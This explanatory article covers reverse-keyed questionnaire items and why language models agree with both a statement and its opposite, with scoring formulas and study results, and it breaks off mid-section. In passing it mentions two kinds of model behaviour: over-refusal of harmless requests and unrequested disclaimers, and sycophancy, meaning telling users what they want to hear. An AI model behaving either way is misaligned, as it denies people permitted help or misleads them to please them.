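# Reverse-keyed item inconsistency in language model personality questionnaires

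## What is a reverse-keyed item, and how is it scored?

A reverse-keyed item is a statement in a personality questionnaire for which agreement indicates less of the trait that the scale measures. On an Extraversion scale, "I have little to say" is reverse-keyed, while "I start conversations" is forward-keyed because agreeing indicates more Extraversion. Psychologists have mixed the two kinds of item since the 1930s, mainly to catch respondents who agree with whatever they read.

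Researchers now give the same questionnaires to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They use the scores to describe a model's personality, or to check whether an attempt to change it has worked. But models often agree with both a forward-keyed item and a reverse-keyed item for the same trait, which is called double endorsement. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) gives the pair "I am introverted" and "I am extraverted" as an example.

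### The Big Five and its questionnaires

Most of this work uses the Big Five, a set of five broad dimensions of how people differ in thinking, feeling and behaving. They are Extraversion, Agreeableness, Conscientiousness, Neuroticism (a tendency toward anxiety, sadness and mood swings) and Openness (curiosity, imagination and an interest in art). Soto and John (2017), in *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)*, call the last two Negative Emotionality and Open-Mindedness, and some scales measure the opposite of Neuroticism, called Emotional Stability.

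A respondent rates each statement from 1 to 5. Depending on the questionnaire, 1 means "disagree strongly" or "very inaccurate" and 5 means "agree strongly" or "very accurate".

Four inventories come up again and again:

- The *Big Five Inventory (BFI)*, or BFI-44, has 44 short phrases such as "Is talkative". Sixteen of them are reverse-keyed, unevenly spread: three of the eight Extraversion items, but only two of the ten Openness items.
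- The BFI-2 is its 60-item successor. Each of the five traits has twelve items, six forward-keyed and six reverse-keyed.
- The 50-item Big Five markers come from the International Personality Item Pool, or IPIP, a public-domain collection of questionnaire statements. Each trait has ten items, and the number of reverse-keyed ones runs from three to eight.
- The IPIP-NEO has 300 items, ten for each of 30 narrower traits called facets. Johnson (2014), in *Measuring thirty facets of the Five Factor Model*, cut it to 120 items, four per facet.

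In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave a model each IPIP-NEO item in a fresh chat, worded as it had been for people, and told the model to reply with one of the valid answers and nothing else.

### Negations and opposites

The ten Extraversion items among the IPIP markers show what the two keys look like in practice.

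| Forward-keyed | Reverse-keyed |
| --- | --- |
| Am the life of the party | Don't talk a lot |
| Feel comfortable around people | Keep in the background |
| Start conversations | Have little to say |
| Talk to a lot of different people at parties | Don't like to draw attention to myself |
| Don't mind being the center of attention | Am quiet around strangers |

Two of the five reverse-keyed items ("Don't talk a lot" and "Don't like to draw attention to myself") negate a description of an extravert. The other three, such as "Am quiet around strangers", describe an introvert without a negation. A respondent who overlooks the "don't" will answer the two negated items backwards but still answer the other three correctly, so an analysis that pools all five can hide the source of the errors.

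Negation and keying are separate properties. The last forward-keyed item in the table contains "don't", but agreeing with it still indicates more Extraversion. Solís Salazar uses honesty to show the general pattern. "Not honest" is a negation, "dishonest" is an opposite, and "not dishonest" negates the opposite, so it points the same way as "honest". For this reason, Baumgartner, Weijters and Pieters (2018), in *Misresponse to survey questions*, treat wrong answers to reversed items, negated items and items built on an opposite concept as three different things to measure.

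The two methods also produce items with different meanings. The review *Advancing the psychometrics of reverse-keyed items* (2025) notes that someone who agrees with "I am not very happy" may be miserable or may just feel neutral. Agreement with "I am sad" is much less ambiguous.

Whether an item is reverse-keyed depends on which end of the dimension the scale is named after. "Worries a lot" is forward-keyed on the BFI-44's Neuroticism scale, but the nearly identical "Worry about things" is reverse-keyed on the IPIP markers' Emotional Stability scale.

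### Recoding

The scorer has to recode reverse-keyed answers before averaging. The IPIP scoring rule assigns "very accurate" a 5 on a forward-keyed item and a 1 on a reverse-keyed one, "moderately accurate" a 4 and a 2, and so on. Recoding therefore replaces a raw answer x on a reverse-keyed item with 6 − x, so a 2 on "Don't talk a lot" becomes a 4, and a 3 stays a 3. After recoding, a high number means more of the trait on every item, and the scale score is the mean (or the sum) of all the items.

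Averaging the recoded responses also hides contradictions. If a respondent gives 5 to both "Start conversations" and "Have little to say", the second response is recoded as 1, and the two average to 3. Anyone who sees only the scale score cannot distinguish this respondent from one who chose 3 both times.

### Why test makers mix the keys

If every item on an Extraversion scale were forward-keyed, a high average could come from an extravert or from someone who agrees with everything. Response bias is a tendency to answer toward one end of the scale regardless of the item's content, and acquiescence, or yes-saying, is response bias toward agreement. With only forward-keyed items, researchers can't separate either one from the trait.

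Reverse-keyed items help distinguish a trait from response bias, because the trait moves raw answers to forward- and reverse-keyed items in opposite directions, while the bias moves them in the same direction. An extravert agrees with "Start conversations" and disagrees with "Have little to say", whereas a yes-sayer agrees with both. Rensis Likert, for whom Likert scales are named, suggested in 1932 that half of a scale's statements should refer to the opposite pole. Such a scale is called balanced. Soto and John deliberately balanced the BFI-2 so that whatever yes-saying adds to the score through the forward-keyed items, it subtracts through an equal number of reverse-keyed ones.

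The IPIP guidance also recommends alternating the keys because a run of similar items encourages people to tick the same box all the way down. *Advancing the psychometrics of reverse-keyed items* adds that mixed keys help cover the full range of a trait. Disagreement with "Am the life of the party" might come from a recluse or from someone of average sociability, and only an item aimed at the quiet end can tell them apart.

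Not everyone thinks balance is worth its drawbacks. Weijters and Baumgartner (2012), in *Misresponse to reversed and negated items in surveys*, recommend keeping reversed items but warn that they can lower reliability and make answers split statistically into more dimensions than the trait should have. When Johnson shortened the IPIP-NEO, he decided against requiring two forward-keyed and two reverse-keyed items per facet, partly because he considered internal consistency (how closely the answers to a scale's items move together) more important than balance. He also called yes-saying a "hypothetical" bias. As a result, all four of his Anxiety items are forward-keyed, while three of the four Immoderation items are reversed. But Soto and John point out that yes-saying inflates the internal consistency of an unbalanced scale, so a test maker who selects items for consistency may partly be selecting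 for the bias.

### Separating the trait from the bias

Meyer and colleagues put the argument into an equation. A respondent's answer x to one item is

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

The answer to an item is m + k(θ − m) + b + ε, where m is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a 1 to 5 scale) and k is the key, +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. θ is the respondent's level of the trait on the same scale, b is the response bias (positive for yes-saying, negative for no-saying), and ε is noise particular to the item.

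Now take a respondent's mean raw answer to the forward-keyed items, F, and the mean raw answer to the reverse-keyed items before recoding, R. With enough items the noise roughly averages out, which leaves

F = 3 + (θ − 3) + b = θ + b

R = 3 − (θ − 3) + b = 6 − θ + b

The bias enters both lines with the same sign and the trait enters with opposite signs. Subtracting the second line from the first removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

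trait estimate = 3 + (F − R)/2

bias estimate = (F + R)/2 − 3

Sühr and colleagues use a different-looking measure that they call agree bias. They recode first, then subtract the mean of the reverse-keyed items from the mean of the forward-keyed ones. The recoded reverse mean is 6 − R, so

agree bias = F − (6 − R) = F + R − 6 = 2 × bias estimate

The two measures therefore carry the same information, but an agree bias of 1.0 corresponds to a bias estimate of 0.5, which is easy to overlook when comparing papers.

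The respondent agrees on average with both kinds of item (F and R both exceed 3) exactly when the bias estimate is larger than the distance between the trait estimate and 3. A positive bias estimate therefore does not by itself imply double endorsement. For example, with F = 4.5 and R = 2.1, the bias estimate is 0.3, but the respondent clearly agrees with the forward-keyed items and disagrees with the reverse-keyed ones.

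Because answers must fall between 1 and 5, the size of the bias estimate and the distance of the trait estimate from 3 cannot add up to more than 2. A respondent with the largest possible bias estimate, 2, must therefore get a trait estimate of 3. In that case the answers contain no information about the trait, so the 3 does not indicate average extraversion.

The equation also provides a test for a whole group of respondents. The two means, F and R, will correlate negatively if respondents differ mainly in the trait and positively if they differ mainly in response bias. Under the model, if trait and bias are independent, the covariance of F and R equals the variance of b minus the variance of θ.

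This deliberately simple model treats every item as equally responsive to the trait and equally easy to agree with. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out item difficulty and any preference for extreme or middle answers. If a scale's reverse-keyed items are milder statements than its forward-keyed ones, respondents will agree with them more readily, and the bias estimate will include that extra agreement even though nobody was yes-saying.

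### A small example by hand

Suppose a model gives these raw answers to six of the Extraversion items.

| Item | Key | Raw answer | Recoded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start conversations | forward | 5 | 5 |
| Feel comfortable around people | forward | 4 | 4 |
| Am the life of the party | forward | 3 | 3 |
| Don't talk a lot | reverse | 2 | 4 |
| Have little to say | reverse | 3 | 3 |
| Keep in the background | reverse | 4 | 2 |

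The forward-keyed mean is F = (5 + 4 + 3)/3 = 4, and the raw reverse-keyed mean is R = (2 + 3 + 4)/3 = 3. The trait estimate is 3 + (4 − 3)/2 = 3.5, and the bias estimate is (4 + 3)/2 − 3 = 0.5. Recoding the reverse-keyed mean gives 6 − 3 = 3. The agree bias is therefore 4 − 3 = 1, which is twice the bias estimate, as expected.

The ordinary scale score is the mean of the last column, 21/6 = 3.5. It matches the trait estimate because the scale is balanced. The same model would score 4 on the forward-keyed items alone and 3 on the reverse-keyed items alone. Another model with F = 3.5 and R = 2.5 would have no bias but would also score 3.5 on the full scale.

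### The score of a model that agrees with everything

On an unbalanced scale the bias no longer cancels. Let p be the share of reverse-keyed items. The scale score is then

(1 − p)F + p(6 − R) = θ + (1 − 2p)b

If a scale has no reverse-keyed items, yes-saying raises the score by the full amount of the bias. The bias cancels out when half the items are reverse-keyed (p = 0.5), and yes-saying lowers the score when more than half are.

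The extreme case is a model that answers 5 to everything. Its forward-keyed items count as 5 and its recoded reverse-keyed items count as 1, so it scores

5(1 − p) + 1p = 5 − 4p

A respondent who answers 5 to every item on a 1-to-5 scale scores an average of 5 if all the items are forward-keyed and 3 if half are reverse-keyed. On real inventories, the score can fall anywhere between the two, and it is sometimes below 3 because more than half the items are reverse-keyed.

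| Scale | Reverse-keyed items | p | Score of an all-5 model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IPIP markers, Extraversion | 5 of 10 | 0.50 | 3.0 |
| IPIP markers, Agreeableness | 4 of 10 | 0.40 | 3.4 |
| IPIP markers, Conscientiousness | 4 of 10 | 0.40 | 3.4 |
| IPIP markers, Emotional Stability | 8 of 10 | 0.80 | 1.8 |
| IPIP markers, Intellect/Imagination | 3 of 10 | 0.30 | 3.8 |
| BFI-44, Extraversion | 3 of 8 | 0.375 | 3.5 |
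| BFI-44, Openness | 2 of 10 | 0.20 | 4.2 |
| BFI-2, any trait | 6 of 12 | 0.50 | 3.0 |
| IPIP-NEO-300, Neuroticism | 27 of 60 | 0.45 | 3.2 |
| IPIP-NEO-120, Anxiety facet | 0 of 4 | 0 | 5.0 |
| IPIP-NEO-120, Immoderation facet | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 2.0 |

The first five rows make up a complete Big Five profile that looks like a believable character who is bright, reasonably pleasant, and rather neurotic, but the profile comes entirely from how the items are keyed. On the 120-item IPIP-NEO, answering 5 to every item produces a profile of someone who is as anxious as the scale allows and has good control over cravings.

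Soto and John mention correcting individual answers before scoring by subtracting the respondent's mean raw answer over the whole questionnaire from each one. For a model that answers 5 to every item, every corrected answer is zero, so the profile disappears. The method depends on the questionnaire's content being balanced, because otherwise the mean partly reflects the respondent's traits as well as bias.

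### When agreeing with both is not a contradiction

Some people who are reserved with strangers enjoy parties. They can truthfully agree with both "Am quiet around strangers" and "Talk to a lot of different people at parties", although the IPIP key counts the first against Extraversion and the second toward it. Shyness is related to low sociability but is not the same as low sociability. Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *Shyness and Sociability Scales for Adults (authorized English version)* measures the two traits separately, and their scores correlate at only about −.50, so one accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation in the other.

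Wording can also make an item easy to agree with. The BFI-44 counts "Can be tense" toward Neuroticism and "Is relaxed, handles stress well" against it. Nearly everyone can be tense on occasion, so a calm person can sensibly rate both items 4.

People may also give the same answer to seemingly opposed items for a purely logical reason. Logicians distinguish contradictories, such as "alive" and "dead", where one of the two must be true, from contraries, such as "tall" and "short", where both can be false. A person of average height is neither tall nor short, and Kam, Meyer and Sun (2021) argue in *Why Do People Agree With Both Regular and Reversed Items* that such middling respondents are answering logically. If this person answers 2 to both "I am tall" and "I am short", the formulas above give a bias estimate of −1. If the items are reworded as "I am not short" and "I am not tall", the same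 person answers 4 to both and the estimate becomes +1, although there was no response bias in either case.

Swain and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing three sources of misresponse to reversed Likert items*, define misresponse as answering a regular and a reversed item on the same side of the midpoint, and put the rate in people at about 20%. If Kam, Meyer and Sun are right, some of those responses are not errors.

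A respondent can consistently disagree with two contraries (statements that can both be false but not both true), agree with two negated ones, or agree with two items that are not really about the same thing, but cannot consistently give a 5 to both "Is talkative" and "Tends to be quiet". For less clear cases, the best available check is probably to give people the same items, since wording that encourages agreement with both should raise their bias estimates as well as a model's.

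## How often do language models agree with both a statement and its opposite?

The rate varies widely between models. In the most recent direct count, from September 2026, nine models gave contradictory answers to between 0.5% and 24% of opposite-worded item pairs, compared with about 8% for people. A few models give the same answer to every item of a 300-item questionnaire.

The models in these studies were not deliberately pushed toward any one trait, though two of the studies gave them a biography or a demographic profile to answer from.

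### Three chat models in 2023

In an early measurement, Sühr and colleagues gave the 50 IPIP markers to three chat models: the June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. They compared the models' answers with those of 1,015,342 people who had filled in the same questionnaire online. The average person's agree bias was close to zero, while GPT-4's was 0.6 and GPT-3.5's and Llama 2's were both 1.5.

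Agree bias is the sum of the two raw means minus 6, so a value of 1.5 means that F and R add up to 7.5. Unless one of them was 4.5 or higher, the model agreed on average with both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. A much wider range of consistent answers could produce GPT-4's sum of 6.6, including F = 4.5 and R = 2.1.

The significance test measured how unusual each model's agree bias would be if the model were one more person in the human sample. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were very unusual (p < 0.005). GPT-4 had a larger agree bias than 89% of people, which was not statistically significant.

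The measure also pools all five traits, which can make a consistent respondent appear biased toward agreeing. Only two of the ten Emotional Stability items are forward-keyed, compared with seven of the ten Intellect items, so Intellect has more weight in the forward-keyed mean and Emotional Stability has more in the reverse-keyed mean. Under the IPIP key, a perfectly consistent respondent who scores one point higher on Agreeableness, Conscientiousness and Intellect than on the other two traits gets an agree bias of about 0.27. A chat assistant might well have such a profile. This could account for a good part of GPT-4's 0.6, but not for the 1.5 of the other two models.

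### Antonym pairs in 2025

Mercer, Martin and Swatton (2025), in *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations*, tested single adjectives and their antonyms. They had GPT-4 write biographies for 310 fictional people, or "agents", whose occupations roughly followed the census of England and Wales. Answering as each agent, GPT-4 then rated itself on about 1,700 adjectives, using a nine-point scale, and gave a reason for every rating. They aimed to repeat the 2004 study behind HEXACO, a six-trait alternative to the Big Five.

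The adjectives included 342 antonym pairs, such as "kind" and "unkind". Mercer and colleagues scored each pair from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the two ratings mirror each other exactly and each level of discrepancy costs 0.125. If a and b are the two ratings on a scale from 1 to 9, this amounts to

consistency = 1 − |a + b − 10|/8

The agents averaged 0.812, a discrepancy of about one and a half levels per pair. Pairs ranged from 0.06 to 0.99, and 83% of them scored at least 0.75, which Mercer and colleagues call strong consistency. That threshold is fairly lenient, because an agent that mildly endorses both "kind" and "unkind", rating itself 6 on each, scores 0.75. The researchers give no figure for people on the same pairs, so it's hard to say whether 0.812 is high or low.

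The pairs with the lowest scores are more informative than the average, because several of them don't involve double endorsement at all:

- "Derogatory" and "underogatory" scored 0.06. More than 80% of the agents called both words extremely inaccurate. The second word is so rare that the *Oxford English Dictionary* has a single example of it, from 1659.
- "Ladylike" and "unladylike" scored 0.289. Of the 200 agents that answered inconsistently, 199 were male characters, who rejected both words. Female characters did the same with "manly" and "unmanly".
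- "Impressionable" and "unimpressionable" scored 0.309, and here the agents really did endorse both. They took the first to mean open to new ideas and the second to mean steadfast.

The score penalises rejecting both a word and its opposite exactly as much as endorsing both. If a man says that neither "ladylike" nor "unladylike" describes him, his answer therefore counts as a complete contradiction, even though he isn't obviously confused.

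### 56 models and 20,993 people

In June 2026, Meyer and colleagues published a much larger comparison. They gave the IPIP-NEO-300 to 56 models and compared the results with archived answers from 20,993 people to the same items. Forty-six of the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and had between 1 and 70 billion parameters. The other ten were proprietary: three Claude models, three GPT-5.4 models, two Qwen models, one Gemini and one Grok. They ran the models at temperature zero, which removes random variation from the answers.

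Their main test was the correlation between F and R across respondents, which is negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait and positive if they differ mainly in response bias. For every trait, the correlation was strongly negative for people and strongly positive for models.

| Trait | All 56 models | 51 models that varied their answers | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Openness | +.73 | +.63 | −.73 |
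| Conscientiousness | +.64 | +.57 | −.74 |
| Extraversion | +.81 | +.74 | −.75 |
| Agreeableness | +.61 | +.55 | −.69 |
| Neuroticism | +.68 | +.59 | −.82 |

The middle column leaves out five models that gave the same number to all 300 items: Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, gemma-3-1b-it, SmolLM3-3B, Ministral-8B-Instruct-2410 and TildeOpen-30b. F equals R for these models, so they fall exactly on the upward-sloping line and strengthen the correlation, but it remains clearly positive without them.

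Meyer and colleagues then converted the correlations into shares of variance. Ignoring item noise, which matters little with at least 24 items of each key per trait, the response equation gives

ρ = (σ²_b − σ²_θ)/(σ²_b + σ²_θ)

where ρ is the correlation between F and R, σ²_b is the variance of the bias across respondents, and σ²_θ is the variance of the trait. Rearranging gives

share due to bias = σ²_b/(σ²_b + σ²_θ) = (1 + ρ)/2

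Across the five traits, bias accounts for 81–90% of the variation between models and 9–16% of the variation between people. For example, ρ = +.81 for Extraversion in models gives about 90%, and ρ = −.82 for Neuroticism in people gives 9%. The same formula gives roughly 78–87% for the middle column, so the five constant responders don't explain the result.

Some models are biased toward the top of the scale and others toward the bottom, so a model that contradicts itself may reject both "Start conversations" and "Have little to say" instead of endorsing both. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found a similar split on logic questions, where some current models lean strongly toward answering yes and others toward answering no.

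### Do larger and newer models do better?

Among the 46 open-weight models, larger models tended to be slightly less biased. The correlation between the size of the bias and the logarithm of the parameter count was between −.14 and −.25, depending on the trait, and none of the five correlations was statistically significant. Even the strongest correlation means that the logarithm of the parameter count explains only about 6% of the variance in bias.

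The proprietary models were less biased than the open-weight ones, significantly so on Agreeableness and Neuroticism. How they compare with people depends on the human figure used. Compared with the median person, the proprietary models had about the same bias on Agreeableness and Conscientiousness, roughly twice as much on Openness and Extraversion, and an amount in between on Neuroticism.

Meyer and colleagues prefer to compare each model with the average human, whose answers are the mean of everyone's answers. They argue that this is fairer because it removes noise from individual responses, and they find that both open-weight and proprietary models are consistently more biased than the average human. But averaging over thousands of people also cancels yes-sayers against no-sayers, so the average human would be less biased than a typical person even if everyone answered without noise.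 Comparing models with the median person seems better for judging whether a particular model contradicts itself more than a particular human would, and the best models fare better on that comparison.

The average-human comparison does show how much the models differ from one another. Meyer and colleagues averaged the absolute bias over 14 measures that had enough items of both kinds, some of personality and some of risk-taking:

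| Respondent | Mean absolute bias |
| --- | --- |
| Average human | 0.09 |
| Least biased model | 0.15 |
| Proprietary models, mean | 0.23 |
| Open-weight models, mean | 0.48 |
| Most biased model | 0.99 |

The 14 measures don't all use the same response scale, so these numbers are useful for comparing respondents but aren't points on a 1 to 5 scale. The models were more biased on the risk measures (0.51) than on the personality measures (0.30), so most models' figures would be lower for personality questionnaires alone.

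*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) introduced a questionnaire about things that language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. The 25 models tested were available in early 2026 and included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed answers was at most 0.22 within any of the questionnaire's five factors. This is much smaller than the agree biases of 2023, which may mean that models answer more coherently when the items suit them. However, the way the items were selected makes the models look more consistent. Contreras kept only 100 of the 240 rating items, choosing those that fitted the statistical factors well, and two of the five factors ended up with so few reverse-keyed items that Contreras advises treating them as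 forward-keyed only.

### Why contradictory answers can look reliable

Yes-saying inflates the internal consistency of an unbalanced scale, as Soto and John pointed out for people, and the same thing happens with models.

Meyer and colleagues tested this on 29 measures: the five IPIP-NEO traits and 24 measures of risk-taking. The risk measures included questionnaires and choice tasks, such as picking between two gambles. In a choice task, labeling the risky gamble "B" in some problems and "A" in others is equivalent to reverse-keying. For each measure, they computed the average correlation between items across models. This average correlated −.95 with the measure's share of reverse-keyed items, compared with −.41 for people.

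The response equation predicts this pattern. After recoding, a forward-keyed answer equals θ + b plus noise, and a reverse-keyed answer equals θ − b plus noise. If trait and bias are independent, two items with the same key have a covariance of σ²_θ + σ²_b, and two items with opposite keys have a covariance of σ²_θ − σ²_b. Averaging over all pairs of items on a long scale, with a share p of reverse-keyed items, gives

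average covariance ≈ σ²_θ + (1 − 2p)²σ²_b

The bias contributes as much to apparent consistency as the trait does when p = 0, but the bias term disappears when p = 0.5, leaving only the trait.

The results for models match this formula for both unbalanced and balanced measures. On measures with no or almost no reverse-keyed items, the average correlation between items was 0.61. Cronbach's alpha, the most common index of internal consistency, ranged from 0.85 to 0.96, which psychologists ordinarily consider good to excellent. On balanced measures, the average correlation fell to about zero, which suggests that there was hardly any trait variance.

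Alpha normally runs from 0 to 1, but it went negative on balanced measures, reaching −0.52 on one choice task. Alpha is negative when the average covariance between items is negative. On a balanced scale with n items, that average is exactly σ²_θ − σ²_b/(n − 1), because an item can't be paired with itself and so opposite-key pairs slightly outnumber same-key pairs. If the trait variance σ²_θ is close to zero, the average is negative.

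The relationship persisted when Meyer and colleagues varied whether the model could see its earlier answers, how they extracted the answer, and the order of the response options. The correlations were between −.83 and −.95 in all ten conditions. Dividing the models into two groups at 7.5 billion parameters also made almost no difference.

All five personality scales have between 40% and 60% reverse-keyed items, so the measures at the one-sided end of the range are all about risk. The result for one-sided personality scales is therefore an extrapolation, though the equation gives a good reason to expect it.

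### Variation between models and contradiction within a model

The "81–90% due to bias" figure describes how models differ from one another, not how often they contradict themselves. It can be high even when no model contradicts itself, as two invented groups of models illustrate.

In the first group, every model has a trait estimate of exactly 4, and the bias estimates range from −0.3 to +0.3. Bias therefore accounts for all the variation between models. But F is between 3.7 and 4.3 and R is between 1.7 and 2.3, so every model agrees on average with the forward-keyed items and disagrees with the reverse-keyed ones.

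In the second group, every model has a bias estimate of exactly +1, and the trait estimates range from 2.5 to 3.5. Because bias is constant, it accounts for none of the variation. But F and R are both between 3.5 and 4.5 for every model, so all the models agree on average with both kinds of item.

In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) gave a Big Five questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families and found that differences between models made up only 3% of the total variance in scores. If something similar were true of Meyer and colleagues' models, bias would account for most of a fairly small amount of variance. The two studies used different questionnaires and models, so their percentages can't meaningfully be multiplied together. Still, the 3% figure is a reason not to treat a share of between-model variance as a measure of how incoherent models are.

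An individual model agrees with both a statement and its opposite when its bias estimate exceeds the distance of its trait estimate from 3. Meyer and colleagues found that the models' trait estimates cluster near the midpoint, so even a small bias toward agreeing can produce this inconsistency. A person with a pronounced trait could have the same bias and still answer coherently.

### Direct counts in September 2026

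In *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues (2026) counted how often each of nine models contradicted itself. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.3, Mistral Small, DeepSeek Flash, Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma 4 31B and Llama 4 Scout. These are the newest models in the studies discussed here, though models released later in the autumn of 2026 came too late to be included.

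The items came from an existing study in which adults answered 117 IPIP statements about the Big Five. Chidichimo and colleagues picked out pairs with opposite wording and counted a contradiction whenever both answers fell on the same side of the midpoint. The models answered as individual participants, using details such as age and education from the participants' records.

People contradicted themselves on about 8% of the pairs. The models ranged from 0.5% to 24%. Qwen had the highest rate, followed by Llama 4 Scout at about 21%.

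The human figure is much lower than the roughly 20% that Swain and colleagues reported for reversed items in 2008. The gap is probably due more to the questions than to the people, because the two studies used different items and these pairs were close opposites. A model's contradiction rate therefore means little without a human rate for the same pairs.

The benchmark included some items twice with identical wording, which helps interpret the two high rates. People gave the same answer both times about 73% of the time. Llama 4 Scout did so about 93% of the time, so its contradictions are unlikely to be random slips. Qwen repeated its answer only 54% of the time, so some of its contradictions may come from generally unstable answers rather than from how it handles opposites.

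The counting rule treats two rejections the same as two endorsements, so 24% is an upper bound on Qwen's rate of double endorsement. The rule also can't detect a model that answers 3 to everything, since a 3 is on neither side of the midpoint. Chidichimo and colleagues acknowledge that endorsing two opposing statements isn't necessarily illogical.

The study was about whether models can stand in for human survey respondents. For that purpose, a rate of 0.5% is also a failure, because real people contradict themselves more often. The low rate is good news for someone checking whether a model's answers are consistent. But the models were answering on behalf of particular people, and most had step-by-step reasoning switched off. Their rates could differ when they answer as themselves or with reasoning switched on.

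### Two indices that are easy to confuse

Published figures for yes-saying need careful reading because two different indices both subtract a reverse-keyed mean from a forward-keyed mean. *Probable but Not Valid* (October 2026), a study of models as survey respondents, corrects an earlier audit that had confused the two. The audit had presented F − R, the raw forward-keyed mean minus the raw reverse-keyed mean, as a measure of agreement. Agree bias subtracts the *recoded* reverse-keyed mean, 6 − R, so it rises when a model agrees more with reverse-keyed items, while F − R falls.

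| Respondent | F | R | F − R | Agree bias, F − (6 − R) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consistent extravert | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Consistent introvert | 1 | 5 | −4 | 0 |
| Agrees with everything | 5 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Answers 3 to everything | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

A respondent who agrees with every statement scores zero on the raw difference, while one who reads every item carefully can score the maximum, so using the raw difference to measure yes-saying would rank them in the wrong order. The corrected index in *Probable but Not Valid* is the average of the two raw means on a 0 to 1 scale, minus 0.5. This equals a quarter of the bias estimate on a 1 to 5 scale.

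The same correction describes a second error, in which the human data file stored answers to 13 reverse-keyed items already reversed, while the models' answers were still raw. A person and a model who gave the same answer therefore appeared to disagree, which roughly doubled the measured difference between them on those items.

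## Why would a model agree with both?

The best-supported cause is response bias, a tendency in many models to favor one end of the scale or one answer word regardless of what the item says. Trouble with negation probably explains less than people often assume, and social desirability causes contradictions only with particular pairs of items. Nobody has shown where the response bias comes from, and the evidence is more useful for ruling out explanations than for establishing one.

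### What makes people contradict themselves

Survey researchers often divide answering a question into four steps: understanding it, retrieving relevant memories, forming a judgment and choosing a response. Weijters, Baumgartner and Schillewaert, in *Reversed Item Bias*, trace different errors to different steps:

- Yes-saying affects the choice of response. *Modeling Wording Effects* describes one theory of how it works: people automatically accept a statement as they read it, and reject it only on a second look. The second look takes effort, so a respondent who skips it agrees with everything.
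- Carelessness affects understanding. After several items about being outgoing, a respondent assumes that the next one points the same way and doesn't notice that it is reverse-keyed.
- Confirmation bias affects memory. A person who reads "I tend to be talkative" thinks of talkative moments, and a person who reads "I tend to be quiet" thinks of quiet ones. When related items come one after another, the same memories carry over to the later items. The score shifts, but the answers don't contradict each other.

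Weijters and colleagues tested these ideas on 306 British adults, who answered self-esteem items in one of three arrangements. To measure yes-saying separately, they averaged each person's agreement with 48 unrelated statements, such as "Fashion is irrelevant". Yes-saying contributed about equally to contradictions in every arrangement. The remaining inconsistency was greatest when a block of items with one key came before the items with the other (variance 0.37), lower when the keys alternated (0.17), and lowest when unrelated items separated them (0.10). Carelessness would produce this order, because people are more likely to stop reading closely during a long run of similar items.

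The second experiment, with 595 American adults and an optimism scale, supported the theory only in part. It included an attention check, an item with instructions to leave it blank. The 4.2% who failed the check contradicted themselves more, but the arrangement of the items did not change this effect. In both experiments, the trait accounted for seven to eight times as much variation in the answers as inconsistency did.

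Reversed wording can also be hard to process, even for someone who is paying attention. In *Assessing three sources of misresponse to reversed Likert items*, Swain and colleagues found that errors increased with the number of mental steps a person needs to compare the item with a belief. Neither inattention nor yes-saying fitted the pattern of errors and response times. Baumgartner and colleagues used eye tracking to separate difficulty from inattention. People who get a tricky item wrong after looking at it for longer have probably struggled with it, while those who don't look longer probably haven't read it properly. They concluded that difficulty may matter more than researchers had assumed.

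Their design also shows how to tell some of the causes apart, using four versions of one statement: "talkative", "not talkative", "quiet" and "not quiet". A careful extravert agrees with "talkative" and "not quiet" and rejects the other two. An extravert who overlooks the word "not" agrees with "talkative" and "not talkative". An extravert who mistakes "quiet" for a sign of extraversion agrees with "talkative" and "quiet".

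An extravert may agree with all four statements because they assume every item points the same way, or because they tend to agree with any statement. Telling these causes apart requires an introvert. An introvert who assumes every item points the same way rejects all four statements, while one who tends to agree with any statement still agrees with them.

In one of the data sets they analyzed, Baumgartner and colleagues estimated how strongly the answers to four versions of an item reflected extraversion. The figure was 1.17 for "talkative", 0.75 for "not talkative", 0.45 for "not quiet" and 0.36 for "quiet". Using "quiet" in place of "talkative" clearly weakened the link to extraversion, whereas the estimated effect of adding "not" was small enough to be due to chance.

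Some of this may not be error, because "quiet" isn't the exact opposite of "talkative". *Advancing the psychometrics of reverse-keyed items* warns that a statistical model can detect answers that don't fit it but can't identify why people gave them. The same warning applies to the bias estimate, because yes-saying, missed negations and badly matched items can all raise it.

The human causes also don't fully apply to language models. A model doesn't get bored, and every word of the item enters its computation. When each item comes in a fresh chat, no earlier items can create a false expectation. Carelessness, as Weijters and colleagues use the term, is therefore an unlikely explanation for contradictions between answers from fresh chats.

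### A lean toward one answer

A language model answers by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). If training has made "5" or "Yes" more probable in general, the content of an item has to outweigh that advantage for the model to answer differently. If this response bias is the cause, the same shift should appear on every trait, in items with or without a negation, and on unrelated statements.

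*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) looked for yes-saying and reported a bias toward the word "no" instead. This is the opposite of what sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to tell users what they seem to want to hear, should produce, though sycophancy is an obvious possible explanation for agreeing with both items.

Braun gave five models questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish, and told them to answer in one word. A neutral version of each question offered two options, such as "Valid" and "Void". Other versions were yes/no questions that asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, or whether the model disagreed. Answering "No" rejects the claim in the first two yes/no versions but accepts it in the "disagree" version.

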